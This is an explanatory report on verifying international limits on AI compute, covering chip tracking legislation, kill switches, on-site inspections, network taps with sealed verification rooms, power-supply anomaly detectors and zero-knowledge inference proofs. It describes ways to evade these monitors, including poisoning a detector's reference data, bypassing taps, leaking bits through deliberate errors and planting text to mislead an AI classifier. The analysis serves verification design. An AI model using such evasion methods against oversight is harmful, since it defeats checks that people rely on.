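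The US Congress may soon require something similar by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills, probably the same ones, to the defense bill. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was not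 yet law.

The act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and an on-site audit is one option. The act's supporters at the Center for AI Safety say this option would accommodate data centers that have no outside connection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and arms inspectors have long preferred short notice for the same reason. The March text also gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the first requirements.

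Industry groups have questioned whether tracking would work at all. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia now requires some customers to use a tracking tool, which makes Foster's account easy to believe, at least for rough location. But his account is weak evidence that the tool would withstand a government trying to fool it.

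### Kill switches and the Chinese response

Foster's original plan went beyond tracking. He told Reuters in 2025 that the bill would also direct regulators to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. Nvidia objected strongly to such ideas. In a company post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read private messages. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. Reber rejected comparisons with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those.

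Fleet Intelligence fits this position fairly well. Nvidia presented it as optional software that customers install themselves. Nvidia also said that it only reads data and cannot switch a chip off. The November requirement weakens the claim that the software is optional, because some buyers must now accept it. The requirement does not affect the objection to kill switches, which applies directly to CNAS's operating licenses.

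Who issues the licenses would matter even more in a treaty, because the issuer could shut down another country's AI by refusing to renew them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that chips could require authorization from several parties together. That would prevent one government from renewing licenses on its own, but if every party had to agree, any of them could still cause a shutdown by refusing.

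China's government treated the American debate as a security threat. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and Reber's post appeared a few days later. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Security was probably not the only motive, since China was also promoting its own chipmakers.

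That reaction was to a proposed system of tracking that one country would impose on another. A mechanism that both governments had negotiated and examined might get a different response, but Chinese officials would still have good reason to check it for undisclosed functions.

### Old chips and foreign chips

Most of these proposals apply to chips that nobody has made yet. Even the signed reports in Fleet Intelligence work only on Nvidia's two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. The Center for AI Safety says location verification prototypes already run on the older H100, so new software could help with some existing chips. The FlexHEG proposal aims to add its hardware to existing chips, but technicians would have to install it in every server, and the verifier would want to watch. Old chips will matter less as data centers replace them, except under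 a low cap or a halt, when even 1,000 H100s could be enough to violate the agreement.

A manufacturer that installs private keys in new chips can also keep copies. If the Huawei chips in the Horinger data center sent reports to American verifiers, the Americans would have to take Huawei's word that nobody in China could forge them. Chinese verifiers would have the same difficulty with Nvidia chips in Tennessee. An open design such as flexHEG would let engineers from both countries study the plans, but they would still have to check that the factories had followed them, by watching production or taking finished chips apart.

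## What inspectors and monitoring equipment inside a data center add

Visiting a chip factory is the most direct way to check whether it has built the agreed features into its chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could take sample chips partway through production and look for those features. The inspectors could also use the factory's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to estimate how many chips it can make.

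An estimate of a plant's capacity gives only an upper limit on how many AI chips it made. Suppose a plant could make 100,000 AI chips a month and declares 60,000. It might have left the remaining capacity idle or used it for phone processors, or it might have made another 40,000 AI chips that nobody registered. To find out, inspectors would have to go through production records or stay at the plant permanently.

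### What inspectors would look for

At a data center, inspectors would compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory, add up the chips' speeds to see whether the site exceeded its limit, and look for tampering. They would also read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors probably could not detect forbidden training without some kind of activity logs.

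At an AI developer, inspectors would review code, check that the company did the required safety tests, and interview staff. Regular interviews would partly make up for the weakness of whistleblower programs in a country that can stop employees from contacting outsiders. The interviews would not help if the government had moved the forbidden work to an organization not registered as an AI developer.

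Challenge inspections would cover suspected sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometers for signs of a nuclear explosion. Inspectors looking for a data center would usually need to enter only one building, but they would have to get there before anyone removed the chips.

### Inspectors first, equipment later

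*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, proposes a treaty that relies heavily on access to data centers. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

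The 16-chip limit works better for enforcing the ban than for enforcing the monitoring rule. If the chips average a fifth of their rated speed, as in the earlier example of a small secret site, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. Sixteen H100s fill just two ordinary AI servers, so many universities and small companies would have to accept monitoring or move their chips to a monitored site.

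Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored sites. Scher and colleagues think a robust check on how the chips are used will probably require this access. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could tell training from inference. As these improved, there would be fewer inspections and owners could use their chips for more purposes. MIRI's earlier study of verification also argued that access can make up for technology that isn't ready yet. Access makes secrets harder to protect, however, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

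A halt could start with even less technology. In the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on things like inspectors and satellites. The data centers could then reopen once better tools were available. This seems right, because an inspector can confirm that a server is off without learning anything about the owner's models.

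*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, relies more on equipment. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require narrow-purpose verification hardware in existing data centers, plus a separate data center, verified by both sides, that could process sensitive data without exposing it. Inspectors might then visit the chips less often, but somebody would have to install the hardware, and both sides would need access to the shared data center.

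### Recording traffic without reading it

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, describes how such equipment might work with chips already in use. Network taps would sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to everything else. Each tap would turn each batch of traffic into a cryptographic commitment called a hash and send only the hash to the verifier. The data center's owner would keep the traffic itself and a list of what each part of it was, such as a customer's question or the model's reply.

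Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data to a sealed room in the data center, where computers with no outside connection check the data against the hashes. The computers then rerun the work to see whether the declared model produces the recorded reply, and check whether the agreement allowed the work. Only a very short verdict leaves the room. The confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

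Re-execution is most useful if it reproduces the original result exactly, which is difficult on AI chips. The chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. A cheater could use these differences to hide information in the model's replies. Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment while a model answers questions.

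*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes an alternative that tolerates some mismatch. The method measures how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of the output. The better the prediction, the less information a cheater can smuggle out about the results of secret work.

Taps are easier to use for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can answer questions mostly by themselves, so a tap around them has to record relatively little. In a large training run, chips across the whole cluster exchange huge amounts of data. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in checking that chips run only permitted models, which could support a halt on all training. A cap would allow some training to continue, so it would require verifying training, which is harder.

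The sealed room could also help check compliance with restrictions on use. An AI system in the room could read a sample of questions and answers and report only whether it found a forbidden use. But deciding what counts as forbidden would take judgment, and a cheater might plant text designed to mislead the system.

All of this depends on controlling the building. Cankaya requires guards, access controls and inspections, because an owner could otherwise run a cable around the tap. The verifier would continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would examine random samples of the equipment. Cameras and sensors could do some of the guarding, but Cankaya doubts that tamper-evident seals and similar technology alone will soon, if ever, be enough against a highly capable state.

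Taps also provide no information about buildings where they aren't installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which develops such a tap, treats preventing undeclared computing as out of scope.

### Whose computers go in the sealed room

The verifier has no reason to believe a verdict from the owner's computer, and the owner will not want to give the verifier's computer access to confidential data. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, and open designs such as flexHEG aim to provide one. Cankaya recommends giving that goal very low priority. Researchers have shown that someone could sabotage a chip during manufacturing by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering its layout. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could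 both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

In Cankaya's design, the owner, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer. All three computers examine the same sample, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The only parts both sides would need to trust are simple ones, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal from one fiber into several. Inspectors could take these parts to a laboratory and cut them open.

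The verifier's computer might still leak what it had seen, for example through tiny variations in the timing or wavelength of its signals. To prevent this, the owner's equipment would convert each signal from light to electricity and back, and send it on at a random time. Deliberate errors are harder to stop. If the verifier programs its computer to give a wrong verdict under some condition, the disagreement reveals one bit of information. With ten such errors, the verifier could learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. That is far too little information to steal a model's weights, but it might be enough to learn whether a site does military work.

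Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of errors and investigate if it is exceeded. They would also need to agree on how to distinguish technical faults from cheating, because treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The system is still a design. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a company that develops verification technology, calls for a red team, a group that would try to defeat such systems and publish its results, including negative ones.

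### Watching a chip's power supply

A sensor on a chip's power supply could show that the chip is doing undeclared work even if no results have left the building. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) describes a test using a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran inference or trained a model.

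Earlier detectors were built from examples of AI training. Kimpson reports that one of them, by Rahman and Tajdari, was 98 percent accurate but caught only 43 percent of one disguised form of training that was not among its examples. Kimpson's detector was built only from examples of permitted work, and it flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

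Kimpson also ran the detector continuously on recordings in which training alternated with permitted inference. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes, some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, which has to come from the operator's own chip. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second stretches of permitted work, about 28 minutes. Adding 18 stretches of training, or a minute and a half, made the detector miss all the training in the run that most resembled permitted work. The detector still caught ordinary training in more than 99 percent of cases and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test.

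Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording. The verifier should also spread the recording over several sessions, because a short reference made on one day raised false alarms on 29 percent of permitted inference from other days. The operator must not be able to touch the probe. So this method, too, needs people or secure equipment at the site.

The detector also can't distinguish between types of undeclared work. It reacted to undeclared non-AI computing almost as strongly as to training, so someone would have to investigate each alarm. Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model, with disguises that did not adapt to the detector. The results justify trying the method on a cluster, but nobody could rely on it in a treaty yet.

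### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so an owner could prove that a particular model gave an answer without showing the model to anyone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this. The owner commits to the model's weights, then produces a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

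Producing the proofs with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). One H100 could process about 110 tokens a second. By comparison, Cankaya cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model on an older chip, or about 2.6 tokens a second.

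A verifier would not need a proof of every answer. If the owner committed to all of them and then had to prove one in 10,000, chosen at random, the added computing would be at most

94 / 10,000 = 0.94 percent

A service that answered a million requests a day would produce 100 proofs a day. If a claim about the model were false for 1 percent of the answers, the verifier would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it with the 300 proofs collected over three days. Each proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds to check.

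FlashProve cannot show that a chip ran nothing else. A chip could answer a question, produce a valid proof, and spend the rest of the hour training a forbidden model. Lui notes that both re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs need additional measures against undeclared computing. Taps and power sensors could serve as those measures, but they would again require physical security. FlashProve also covers only inference. It could support a halt on training, or a rule that only approved models may run, but it could not show that a training run had stayed under a cap.

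### Would states let them in?

Wasil and colleagues expect the answer to depend partly on how much governments distrust one another and how dangerous they think AI is. They suggest that inspectors could have enough access to confirm that no forbidden training is taking place, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. Cankaya's sealed room is one way to provide such access. If it worked, it would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between giving assurance and protecting secrets. But each room is another place where secrets might leak, and states would accept almost no leakage to a rival. Several data centers could share a room, but they would then have to send confidential data to it.

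The inspectors are a risk too, since an intelligence agency might recruit them. Cankaya suggests that the inspected state could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who would watch one another.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centers than about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expect detailed rules to face severe political obstacles. Even ordinary audits need some access and trust, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers that lists human-led audits as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do.

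Western and Chinese scientists have at least supported the research. A statement from their series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, issued in Venice in September 2024, called for international funds to develop verification methods that protect privacy. It proposed that governments first use these methods to check the claims of AI developers, and perhaps later those of other states. That order might suit governments, because each could try out taps and sealed rooms on its own companies before letting a rival's equipment into its data centers.
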